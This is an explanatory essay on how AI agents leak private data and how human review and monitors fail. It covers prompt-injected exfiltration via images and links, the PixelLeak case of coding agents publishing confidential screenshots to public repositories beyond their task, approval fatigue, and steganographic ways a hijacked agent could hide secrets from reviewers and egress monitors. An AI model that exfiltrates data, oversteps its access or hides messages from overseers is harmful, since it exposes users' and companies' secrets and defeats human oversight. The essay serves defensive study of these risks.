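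A message sent only to the user can also leak data to outsiders. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its user's own inbox without approval. An email can include pictures stored on outside servers, and the mail program requests them when the user opens the email. Willison reported in May 2026 that the addresses of those pictures could carry data to an attacker. The data left when the user opened the email, without the agent itself contacting an outside server.

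### PixelLeak: screenshots for the reviewers

Each of these leaks began with an injected instruction. In September 2026 the security company Glow reported a much larger leak that involved no attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub, mostly through their coding agents. The images were spread over more than 900 repositories and included customers' billing records and unreleased products.

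The developers had typically asked an agent to change how an internal program looked and to show reviewers screenshots from before and after the change. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that GitHub's image upload for pull requests worked only in a browser, while the agents worked from a command line. Some agents put the screenshots in a new public repository, where reviewers and anyone else could see them, and linked to them from the private pull request.

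Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a private version of the game Minesweeper. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that the repository was private and that images stored in it would not display for reviewers. It then listed two requirements, that the reviewers could see the images and that the repository contained only the game's one file. A new public repository met both. The agent did not list keeping the images confidential as a requirement.

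At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved this method within a week as a skill (a set of reusable instructions) and applied it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features weeks or months from release. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent published a utility company's billing records while proving it had fixed a billing screen.

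The agent published the screenshots while preparing its proposal, so the review came too late to protect confidentiality, as with a public pull request. The need for review even caused the leak, because the agent published the images for the reviewers to look at. Even a careful reviewer would have been checking the layout of a billing screen, with little reason to ask where the image was stored.

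The companies' other checks missed the screenshots. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account, and programs that scan for leaked passwords read only text. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, points out that the developer saw only a tidy comparison and moved on.

Glow counted the images it found, but its figures don't measure how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled safely. The agents were also not solely responsible. At about a third of the organisations, developers were running a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says agents found the tool themselves at several large organisations, but developers elsewhere may have chosen it.

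A strictly read-only agent could not have caused PixelLeak, because it could not have created a repository. The agents involved worked through the developers' own accounts and could do much of what the developers could. Requiring a person to approve every change to the company's code doesn't make such an agent read-only, because the rule covers one repository and the account can write to others.

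### Approvals that stored passwords

Claude Code asks the user before running a command it doesn't have permission to run, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, the first such approval for a command creates a settings file in the project's folder. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that Claude Code writes the exact text of the command into this file and afterwards runs that command without asking.

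Commands sometimes contain passwords. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks the agent to look something up in a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password, because it can't connect without one. The developer approves the command permanently, which stores the password in plain text in the settings file. If the developer later publishes the project folder on GitHub, including that file, anyone can read the password.

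The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for such files and published its results in November 2026. News reports give different totals, partly because they count different things. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) has the fullest breakdown. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the settings file, and 1,122 of them (about 1.1%) contained a total of 1,379 secrets. It found 1,160 more secrets in older versions of projects, in settings files that teams share and in saved conversations with the agent. The total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, a count Smith (2026) also gives in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files, but that is the number of files that contained secrets.

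Apiiro did not try the credentials, so it is unknown how many still worked. An earlier search of about 46,500 published software packages found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files held live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

The leak grows with the number of approvals. KIberblick reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent Claude models and concluded that it was caused by how Claude Code stores approvals. Better model training would therefore not fix it. Of the 16 coding agents that Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the complete command this way by default.

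Here a person reviewed the agent's command and may have been right to approve it, because it was safe to run. But they were deciding only whether to run the command, not whether to keep a copy of its text in a folder that might become public. Saving the exact text prevents the agent from using the approval for a slightly different command, but it also puts the password in the file. IT Post reports that the head of Claude Code said Anthropic was considering removing secrets from what it saves.

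The same danger exists for any gate that keeps records. If the company with the help page archives every draft its employees reject, anyone who can read the archive can read whatever those drafts quoted from private files.

### Treating every request as an output

The common remedy for the web-fetch leaks is to treat a request to an outside server as an output, whatever the tool's name suggests. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* turns this into a rule for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. A tool's developer can mark it as read-only and mark whether it reaches an "open world" of outside parties, such as the web, or stays within a closed set of systems. Software may always allow a read-only tool that stays within the closed set, but may allow one that reaches the open world only if all its arguments (the data the agent gives it, such as search terms or a web address) are public.

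Microsoft has prototyped a system in GitHub Copilot that uses secrecy labels, like those in GitHub's workflows, to determine what counts as public. The system treats anything the agent derives from private data as private, even if the agent rewords it or sends only part of it.

The labels must also cover the agent's choices. Every link on Paul's site was public text that the site's owner had written, so a check on the text alone would have passed each request. The private information was in which link Claude chose. If an agent has read private data, its choice among public addresses must also be labeled private, or Paul's method would still work.

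This strictness considerably limits what the agent can do. Suppose a stranger on the help page asks why an export fails, and the agent finds in the private source code that a widely used open-source component is to blame. Because the agent has read private code, the rule blocks it from searching the web for a fix, even if the only search terms are the component's name and version. Those terms would tell an outsider which component the company uses, but most companies would accept that disclosure to get the customer an answer.

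The agent could do its web research before opening any private files, and Microsoft suggests that agents that can see the labels might plan their work to avoid such blocks. Searching first doesn't help when only the private file shows what to search for. It also doesn't help an assistant with a memory. Claude's summary of its user goes into every conversation, so Claude could never search the web on its own under a strict version of this rule while its memory was on. Many useful searches also reveal something on purpose. Someone who asks for a clinic near home wants the search to include the town's name.

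The rule for read-only tools would not have stopped PixelLeak, because creating a repository is not a read operation. Microsoft's more general policy, which lets data go only to destinations that match the data's label, would have blocked the upload if the software had labelled the screenshots as private. Neither policy stops a developer from publishing a settings file by hand, because the agent's software does not control that step.

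Exceptions have to come from a person or a written policy. Microsoft's software can block a request that breaks the rule or ask the user about it. Lan and colleagues doubt that asking about every network request would work, because it would remove much of the benefit of automation and users typically can't tell whether a request described as a connection check is genuine. Microsoft agrees that constant approvals make people less attentive. It proposes asking only when the labels show that data would reach someone new, and naming the data and recipient in the question so the user doesn't have to work them out from a web address.

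## An experiment on which requests people approve

An employee who reads a proposal before publication can still approve a leak, because a request may look harmless to someone who can't see the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people make this mistake and whether a better approval screen helps.

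In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from a vendor contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. The researchers call this a cumulative failure, in which a permitted action completes a sequence that the user has forbidden.

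Reviewers face the same difficulty when an agent leaks a secret in pieces. On the help page, one reply might name a component, a later one give the affected version, and a third mention that a fix is due next week. An employee could reasonably approve each reply, but a receiver who combines them learns where to look for an unfixed flaw.

### Four approval screens

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. They don't state whether the assignment was random. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests were harmless and six broke the user's rules. Some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Volunteers could recognize others only from earlier steps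 in the task, which could have up to 12 steps.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Harmless requests approved (of 120) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0: conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| C1: exact action | The exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
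| C2: chronological log | The exact action, the user's original instructions and all earlier steps in order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| C3: consequence display | The same facts as C2, arranged around what the action would do | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

For the invoice request, the consequence display quotes the user's restriction and lists the file and its recipient. It also shows a short statement directly above the decision buttons, saying that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those contents to the auditor. The display highlights the recorded steps behind this statement, and the reviewer can open them. It doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. The log contains the same facts, but a reviewer reading it has to find and connect the relevant steps.

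### More facts or better arrangement

Volunteers with the consequence display approved 37 fewer unsafe requests than those with the conventional prompt. The log, which only added information, accounts for 27 of the 37.

It is less clear which information helped. The log added the user's instructions and the agent's history together, and the first two screens showed neither. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling people the rule. An employee who already knows the company's rules might gain less from the log than these volunteers did.

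The other ten come from the comparison between the log and the consequence display, and they don't show which of the two is better. Each group's 120 unsafe requests went to only 20 people, so one careless volunteer could account for up to six approvals. Hossain and colleagues allowed for differences between people and between scenarios, and estimated that the display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The display could therefore be considerably better than the log or slightly worse. It's also unclear whether the display makes people approve fewer harmless requests. The estimate was a fall of 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5.

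Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the display than with the log, but speed alone is weak evidence of better review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a new interface for checking an agent's answers. They found errors faster than with the existing interface, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Hossain's volunteers showed no such overconfidence, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the display than with the log.

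The violations most relevant to leaks in pieces are those that depended on a connection across several steps. The display made no difference for these, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to convey a chain that runs through several files. The help page would be harder still, because its pieces leave in separate replies, perhaps weeks apart and approved by different employees. A display would need a record that covered all of those replies.

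### Who works out the consequence

The volunteers saw only correct consequence statements, but in a real system, software has to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent actually does and ignores the agent's own account of it. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor marks it as possibly containing data from everything the agent used to make it. If the raw invoice rows went into report.csv, the monitor keeps that record even after the agent renames the file.

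In a test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. The researchers also let it block actions without human approval. Across 120 attacks on each of two small open models, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The volunteers judged different cases, so their error rates aren't directly comparable with the monitor's. Still, there is little reason to ask a person if software can establish that a file breaks a clear rule. Hossain and colleagues propose using people for cases the monitor can't decide.

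The monitor relies on complete records and a rule it can check. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. The help page also has no rule as simple as "summary totals only". Because the agent consults private files for nearly every answer, the monitor would correctly report that nearly every draft came from private material. That wouldn't help the employee tell an acceptable explanation of a bug from one that reveals too much.

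### Approval fatigue

Hossain's volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe. Real reviewers see many more requests, nearly all of them harmless. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers with the consequence display performed exactly as the volunteers did, they would spend roughly nine hours reading for every 1,000 requests and reject about 140 harmless ones. They would have a three-in-four chance of stopping the unsafe one, and few people would keep up that effort.

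Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve too many things. It affects the common safeguard of asking users to approve an agent's individual actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products did this as of April 2026.

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything Claude proposes.

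A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

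With the conventional prompt, Hossain's volunteers had rejected 45% of unsafe requests, many of which looked harmless. One likely reason for the difference is that reviewing requests was the volunteers' whole task, while the prompts interrupted the testers during other work. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change in its product. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default replaced most approval prompts with an automatic check built on a language model. In the same test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and would have let 116 through. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar feature that also depends on a model's judgement, as GitHub's threat detector does. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human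 oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. They also warn that the automatic reviewer does not guarantee security, since testers misled it into approving commands.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Across the whole sample, 21% often did so when the agent asked to read secrets or other sensitive files, which is the first step of a leak, and 36% when it asked to use the internet or another outside service, which is the last. The answers were self-reported and the sample wasn't representative, but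 the results suggest that a company shouldn't infer from good code review that its developers also check what their agents read and send.

Fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval. People also easily approve actions that seem useful, even when nobody asked for them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action were unlikely to tire after only 18 prompts, yet they approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40%). Nearly a third of those approvals were for a harmless call to an airport, but 12 of the 34 participants let the agent read private messages that it didn't need.

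Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive requests they saw. This rate may be high partly because participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. But even counting the requests blocked automatically, the agent carried out more excessive actions than when people decided on every request. A company that reduces the number of prompts, for instance by asking only when labels conflict, also has to make the remaining ones informative.

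*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so closer attention would have helped little.

### Tying an approval to the exact content

Even a careful approval gives no protection if the agent can change the content afterwards. In many systems, the approval is a click on a screen or a line in a log, while the agent holds the credential needed to act. The agent could then send something different from what the person read, or act without asking.

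In October, *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposed a design that prevents this. Software saves a fixed copy of the evidence shown to the reviewer and computes a hash of the content under review. A hash is a short fingerprint that, in practice, changes whenever the content does. After the reviewer approves, edits or rejects the content, the software records the decision, the hash and the current version of the approval policy in a ledger whose existing entries nobody can alter.

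A separate program, the adapter, carries out the action, and only it holds the necessary credential. Before acting, it checks that the content still has the approved hash, that the policy version matches and that the task passed through the required approval step. If any check fails, it blocks the action. When a reviewer edits a draft, the ledger stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

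On the help page, this would stop the agent from getting one reply approved and publishing another, or from posting without approval. It would also let the software apply an earlier decision to a new request only if every detail the policy counts as relevant is the same, and the software would have to write a new ledger entry each time.

A hash of a reply covers its words but not who can read the page where it appears. If someone made a private page public after the approval, the reply would still match the hash. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter scheme, in which each approval can be used only once and lapses if the action's target or the system's state has changed. This scheme could detect the change of audience if the approved state included the page's visibility.

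Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on records of 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions, and on 999 artificial task plans. The software rejected every faulty plan and accepted every sound one, and wherever the records included the content, it reproduced the stored hash. These tests show that the bookkeeping works, but the researchers haven't yet tried the design in a live system or against an attacker. The design also depends on keeping the credential away from the agent. They point out that coding tools such as Claude Code typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent there could bypass the adapter. The ledger also keeps rejected drafts, which may contain secrets that the company has to protect.

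The design also can't correct a bad decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record doesn't mean the reviewer was right. If the user in Hossain's example approves report.csv, the adapter ensures that the auditor receives exactly that file, including all the raw invoice rows.

The consequence display addresses this remaining failure only where the danger is visible in the request or in the recorded steps behind it. Hossain, Yan and Anthropic all tested requests of this kind, which people approved because they lacked information, misjudged the effect or had stopped reading closely. None of them tested whether people can find a message hidden in ordinary-looking text. If an employee approved a reply containing such a message, Guarded Commits would deliver the reply to the receiver unchanged.

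## Simmons's prisoners and the downgraded image: messages the reviewer cannot see

Steganography means hiding a message inside another message that looks ordinary. Its modern theory began in 1983, when Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, imagined two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden acts as a reviewer. He lets them exchange letters, but only through his own agents and only if he can read everything. He also hopes to fool one of them with a forged letter. The prisoners expect this, so they add proof of authorship to each letter. Simmons showed that the proof itself can carry a secret message, so the warden can read every letter, find only innocent text, and still pass on the escape plan.

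### Counting missiles in a thousand silos

The prisoners stand for equipment that monitors arms treaties. A country that wants to detect another's nuclear tests needs sensors on the other's territory. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes seismometers designed to sit in steel tubes inside drill holes filled with concrete. The monitoring country wants proof that the host hasn't altered the readings, and the host wants to inspect everything the foreign equipment transmits.

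In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) explains how both sides could apparently get what they wanted. The sensor adds an agreed pattern to each reading, such as 16 zeros after a 48-bit number, and encrypts the result with a secret key. The host gets a different key, which can decrypt messages but not create them. Before passing on each message, the host decrypts it and checks that it contains only the expected reading. The monitoring country also decrypts the message and checks for the zeros. A forger guessing at random would produce them only once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts.

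The host checks what a message decrypts to, but not which encrypted form the sensor sent. In Simmons's simplest example, every reading has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. Both pass the host's check, but a receiver who knows about the two forms learns one extra bit from which one arrives.

In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) dates their discovery to 1978 and traces it to a plan to let the Soviet Union count American missiles. According to Anderson's chapter, trucks would have moved 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have sent one signed bit, indicating whether the silo held a missile, through an American monitoring station. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so if the sensors could have hidden ten bits in their signatures, Moscow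 would have learned where the missiles were, while the Americans checking the messages saw only the permitted answers.

Some details of this story are uncertain. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) points out that Simmons wrote it down about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood, and one reader there doubts the story's claim that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles. The United States never used the system, and Simmons gave its cost as the reason. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the system, accepted that the hidden channel worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The mathematics does not depend on any of this, and readers can check it in the 1985 paper.

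That paper also shows how much such a channel can carry. In the two signature schemes Simmons examined, a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, another protects against forgery, and the last can carry hidden text, so the hidden message can be as long as the visible one. J. M. Pollard broke one of the schemes within a week of the conference where Simmons presented them, but the other was still enough to demonstrate the channel. By 1998 Simmons estimated that signatures from the most popular schemes could carry a couple of hundred hidden bits.

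These schemes can carry a hidden message because each visible message has many valid signatures. The signer picks one using a random number, and nobody can check how the signer chose that number. Anderson's chapter recommends a scheme such as RSA, in which the message and the key completely determine the signature, so the signer has no choice to exploit. Desmedt's *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* proposes systems that provably contain no such channel, with treaty verification as one of their uses. An agent answering a customer's question can choose among a great many valid replies, and could use that choice to hide a message.

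### A second picture in the file

Downgrading a secret image means lowering its classification so that more people may see it. A person may first inspect the image to make sure it shows nothing secret. *A cautionary note on image downgrading* (Kurak and McHugh, 1992) shows that an image can pass this inspection and still contain a second image.

A computer typically stores the brightness of each dot in a picture as a number from 0 to 255. The eye can't notice a change of one in that number, but a program can read the number exactly. The information hiding homepage's *The image downgrading problem* demonstrates this with a photograph of an arctic hare that also contains part of a picture of an F-15 fighter plane. Changes of one in the brightness numbers are enough to hide 64 kilobytes in the photograph, or more than 500,000 bits. That is about 40 times the maximum a 2,000-character comment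 can carry.

The inspector sees a picture on a screen, but the file that leaves the building contains more than the screen shows, so looking more carefully would not help. Agents also produce images for reviewers, as in the PixelLeak cases, and text, too, can contain information that the screen doesn't show. Metere lists invisible characters, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, and extra spaces.

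Software can remove this kind of hidden data because readers don't need the details that carry it. It can delete invisible characters or round off the brightness values, and people will see the same text or picture. Simmons's prisoners are harder to stop because their secret is in the proof of authorship, which the warden can't delete without making the letter worthless to them. A writer can also encode a message in the choice among several ordinary sentences, and then even someone who examines every bit of the file will find nothing out of place.

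### When a reviewer can only guess

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees an output and has to decide whether the sender produced it in the ordinary way or used it to carry a message. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary sender produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message does. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two, a number that expresses how far apart they are:

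D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same for every output.

Suppose the help-page agent has two equally good wordings for an answer and normally uses each half the time. A tampered agent uses one wording if the answer to some secret question is yes and the other if it is no. If the secret answers are yes three-quarters of the time, the relative entropy is ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼), or about 0.21 bits. If they are yes half the time, the tampered agent uses each wording as often as the honest one, so the relative entropy is zero, even though the receiver still learns one secret answer from each reply.

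Cachin derives limits on how well any warden can detect hidden messages. If the relative entropy is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε, which is at least 86% for the agent that favours one wording. A warden who accepts some false alarms can do better, especially after many replies. With a fixed rate of false alarms and independent replies, the best possible test's chance of missing this agent would eventually halve about every five replies.

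When the relative entropy is zero, reading more replies doesn't help the warden, because none of them contain evidence of a hidden message. The warden will flag message-carrying outputs exactly as often as innocent ones, whatever rule he follows. If he flags 10% of innocent letters, he will also flag 10% of those with hidden messages, which is no better than choosing letters at random. A more attentive employee or a better classifier would face the same limit.

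Cachin warns that the definition depends on how accurately it describes ordinary messages. A secret encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key used only once, looks exactly like random bits. It would be perfectly hidden among prisoners who normally exchanged random bits, but no warden would let them do that. On the help page, concealment depends on how closely a leaking agent's replies match those it would otherwise write. Comparing thousands of logged replies with those of an untampered copy of the model might reveal a small difference, but an employee who judges one draft at a time has no chance of seeing it.

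### What Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved

Cachin's perfect security requires P and Q to be identical. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) requires only that no warden with a realistic amount of computing power can tell them apart.

Their definition is a game. The warden may first look at as many ordinary messages as he likes. He then receives messages from a source that either hides texts of his choice in them or produces ordinary ones, and he has to say which. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "hidden" in the two cases. A system is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden whose computing time is within practical limits.

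Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist for every communication channel with enough variety, on four assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them.
- The sender and receiver share a secret key.
- The sender can draw as many sample messages as needed from the ordinary source, each one independent of the others and suited to the conversation so far.
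- No single message, or block of a message, is ever so predictable that it has a probability of one half or more.

The sender in their construction only sends messages that the ordinary source supplied, and the key determines what each one stands for. The selection looks random to anyone without the key. The proof shows that a warden who could detect the hidden text could also break the cryptographic function the scheme relies on. The method is secure but slow, since each block of output carries at most one bit and correcting errors can double the number of blocks. Sending a 512-bit encryption key could take about 1,000 replies if each block were a whole reply, but one long conversation might be enough if each block were a sentence.

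In the later journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed that one-way functions and the ability to sample are also necessary. Under definitions like Cachin's, two parties can't hide anything securely without a shared secret. But *Public Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) describes methods that work without one, even for parties who have never met. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these methods are secure against wardens with limited computing power.

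### Whether a hijacked agent meets the conditions

A stranger who plants an instruction in a question on the help page can include a key in it. But the company also receives the question and probably logs it, and anyone who finds the key there can decode the replies. The 2004 result removes this obstacle in principle, because the sender no longer needs any information that must be kept secret from the warden.

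Sampling was the weakest point of the 2002 construction, by its inventors' account. If the ordinary messages come from a person, nobody can return that person to an earlier state and ask for a fresh, independent message. A language model comes much closer to the ideal because software can rerun it from the same text many times. But a stranger who injects an instruction doesn't automatically gain that control. The agent would have to write several complete drafts, do exact calculations on them and send the right one. An agent that can run its own code might manage this, but one that only writes text would probably make mistakes. Someone who had tampered with the software around the model could do all of this outside the model, and could also install a key in advance.

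The requirement of variety is easy to meet in free text but hard in a reply that can only be "yes", "no" or a link to the manual.

Researchers have hidden data in text generated by language models, in some cases with a proof that no statistical test can detect it, according to Metere's survey. An injected agent may hide a secret much less well than these purpose-built methods and still get it past the gate, because the employee isn't running the best possible statistical test.

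The theorem affects the company mainly by limiting what it can claim about its reviewers. An employee's approval can show that a reply contains no visible secret, but it can't rule out a hidden one, and under the four assumptions no improvement in detection could change that.

### A warden who edits the letters

The wardens in these proofs are passive, meaning they read and judge messages but don't change them. An employee who can only approve or reject a draft is close to a passive warden. An active warden also alters messages to destroy anything that might be hidden in them. Hopper and colleagues recall that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they meant something. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes an equivalent in arms control, a device still in development called the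 Red Box. It would let a host country review and black out parts of the monitoring data while the other side could still verify that the rest was genuine.

An active warden can destroy a hidden message by editing the letters, even without finding it, so a proof that nobody can detect the message doesn't protect the prisoners. They need a message that survives editing. Hopper and colleagues proved that such messages are also possible if there is a limit to how much the warden can change. A warden who replaced every letter with a blank page would block every hidden message, but the prisoners would then have no reason to write.

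The most reliable kind of editing converts everything to one standard form. Four different pictures can be sent in 24 orders, so the order alone can carry log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits. Software that always sorts the pictures by a fixed rule removes those bits, just as a signature scheme with only one valid signature per message removes the signer's choice. Sorting works only where the order has no purpose. The slides in a presentation have to stay in sequence, so whoever arranges them can still hide information in the order.

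Text has the same limit. Suppose the agent could recommend any of four workarounds for a failed export and could word each in 64 ways. It then has 256 possible replies, so its choice can carry eight bits. A perfect rewriter would reduce the 64 wordings of each workaround to one, which removes six bits. The other two would remain because merging the four workarounds would change the advice. The company could have the rewriter always recommend the same workaround, but then the company would be answering the question itself, as in Lampson's masking. The more acceptable answers the gate leaves open, the more bits the agent can send by choosing among them.

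No perfect rewriter exists for ordinary language, since people disagree about which sentences mean the same thing. A language model can paraphrase a reply, but it may paraphrase different originals differently, and some of the agent's choices, such as which point comes first, can survive. A paraphrase may also introduce errors, so the company should rewrite each draft before the employee sees it. The employee then approves the text that customers will read. Under a scheme like Guarded Commits, rewriting after approval would change the hash and block the reply.

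### The egress monitor of May 2026

Metere's monitor is an active warden in software. It inspects everything an agent tries to send and can pass on, rewrite, delay or cancel each message. Metere argues that detection alone is a losing strategy, because the best steganography is undetectable by design. The monitor therefore concentrates on destroying places where data could be hidden.

Its text section has ten stages, which do three kinds of work:

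| Work | What the stages do | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Block passwords and tagged sensitive values; estimate how much random-looking data a message contains; flag near-identical repeats | Blocking is on; the rest only keep a log |
| Rewriting | Delete invisible characters, replace lookalike letters and sort data fields; even out spacing and punctuation; reduce synonyms and grammatical variants to one form, or have a language model rephrase the whole text | Only the deletions, replacements and sorting are on |
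| Limiting | Delay messages, restrict their number and rate, and send filler | Log only; filler is off |

The two methods for handling word choice are alternatives, so at most nine of the ten stages are used together. The delays and filler act on timing channels, which need different defences.

The monitor also keeps a budget of bits for each destination. A scanner estimates how much hidden data each message the agent sends could contain and deducts that amount. Text in base64, a common way to write binary data with 64 characters, counts as up to six bits per character because log₂ 64 = 6. The budget refills at a fixed rate, and once it is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Metere deliberately overestimates the hidden data, which is safer but can penalise a harmless attachment.

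To test the monitor, Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide data in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, along with programs that try to recover it. He measured the residual capacity, which is the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones. The capacity is one bit per hidden bit if the receiver recovers everything, and zero if the receiver's output is unrelated to what the agent hid. With every stage on, the residual capacity was zero for fourteen of the fifteen programs.

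The exception hides data in the overall brightness of each picture in a series. Giving every picture the same brightness would make dark and light charts look alike, so the monitor allows eight levels. Each picture can still carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of hidden data.

The default setting performs much worse, removing an average of 60.2% of the capacity of the text and timing channels. The programs that used spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 all got their complete message through, although the monitor recorded a warning every time. Metere chose this default because a monitor that rewrites everything from the first day would damage legitimate messages. A company that keeps this default would record these leaks but not stop them.

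### What the zeros mean

Metere built the monitor and chose the tests, and his company, Enclawed, offers the monitor as part of its product. He published the method so that others can add their own hiding programs. That would be worth doing, because a residual capacity of zero means only that one receiver recovered nothing from one way of hiding a message.

The results of the image tests depend heavily on the choice of program. The monitor rounds off the finest gradations of colour, which destroys data hidden there, as in the arctic hare photograph. Metere acknowledges that data hidden in coarser gradations would survive. Removing those too would begin to damage the picture visibly, so he leaves them alone by default. The zero for this channel therefore applies only to data hidden in the finest gradations, and an attacker who has read the paper would know which gradations the monitor leaves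 alone.

Metere's language tests covered only synonyms, contractions and the choice between active and passive sentences. Without the monitor, the receiver recovered almost everything. With it, the receiver was right 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. But the rule-based stage can merge only the variants its rules cover. Metere expects the rephrasing model to remove much more, including habits of phrasing that no list could cover, but left it out of the measurements because its output varies and the test would need a live model. If the model is unavailable, the original text goes through that stage unchanged. Hidden instructions in the text might also mislead the model as they misled the agent.

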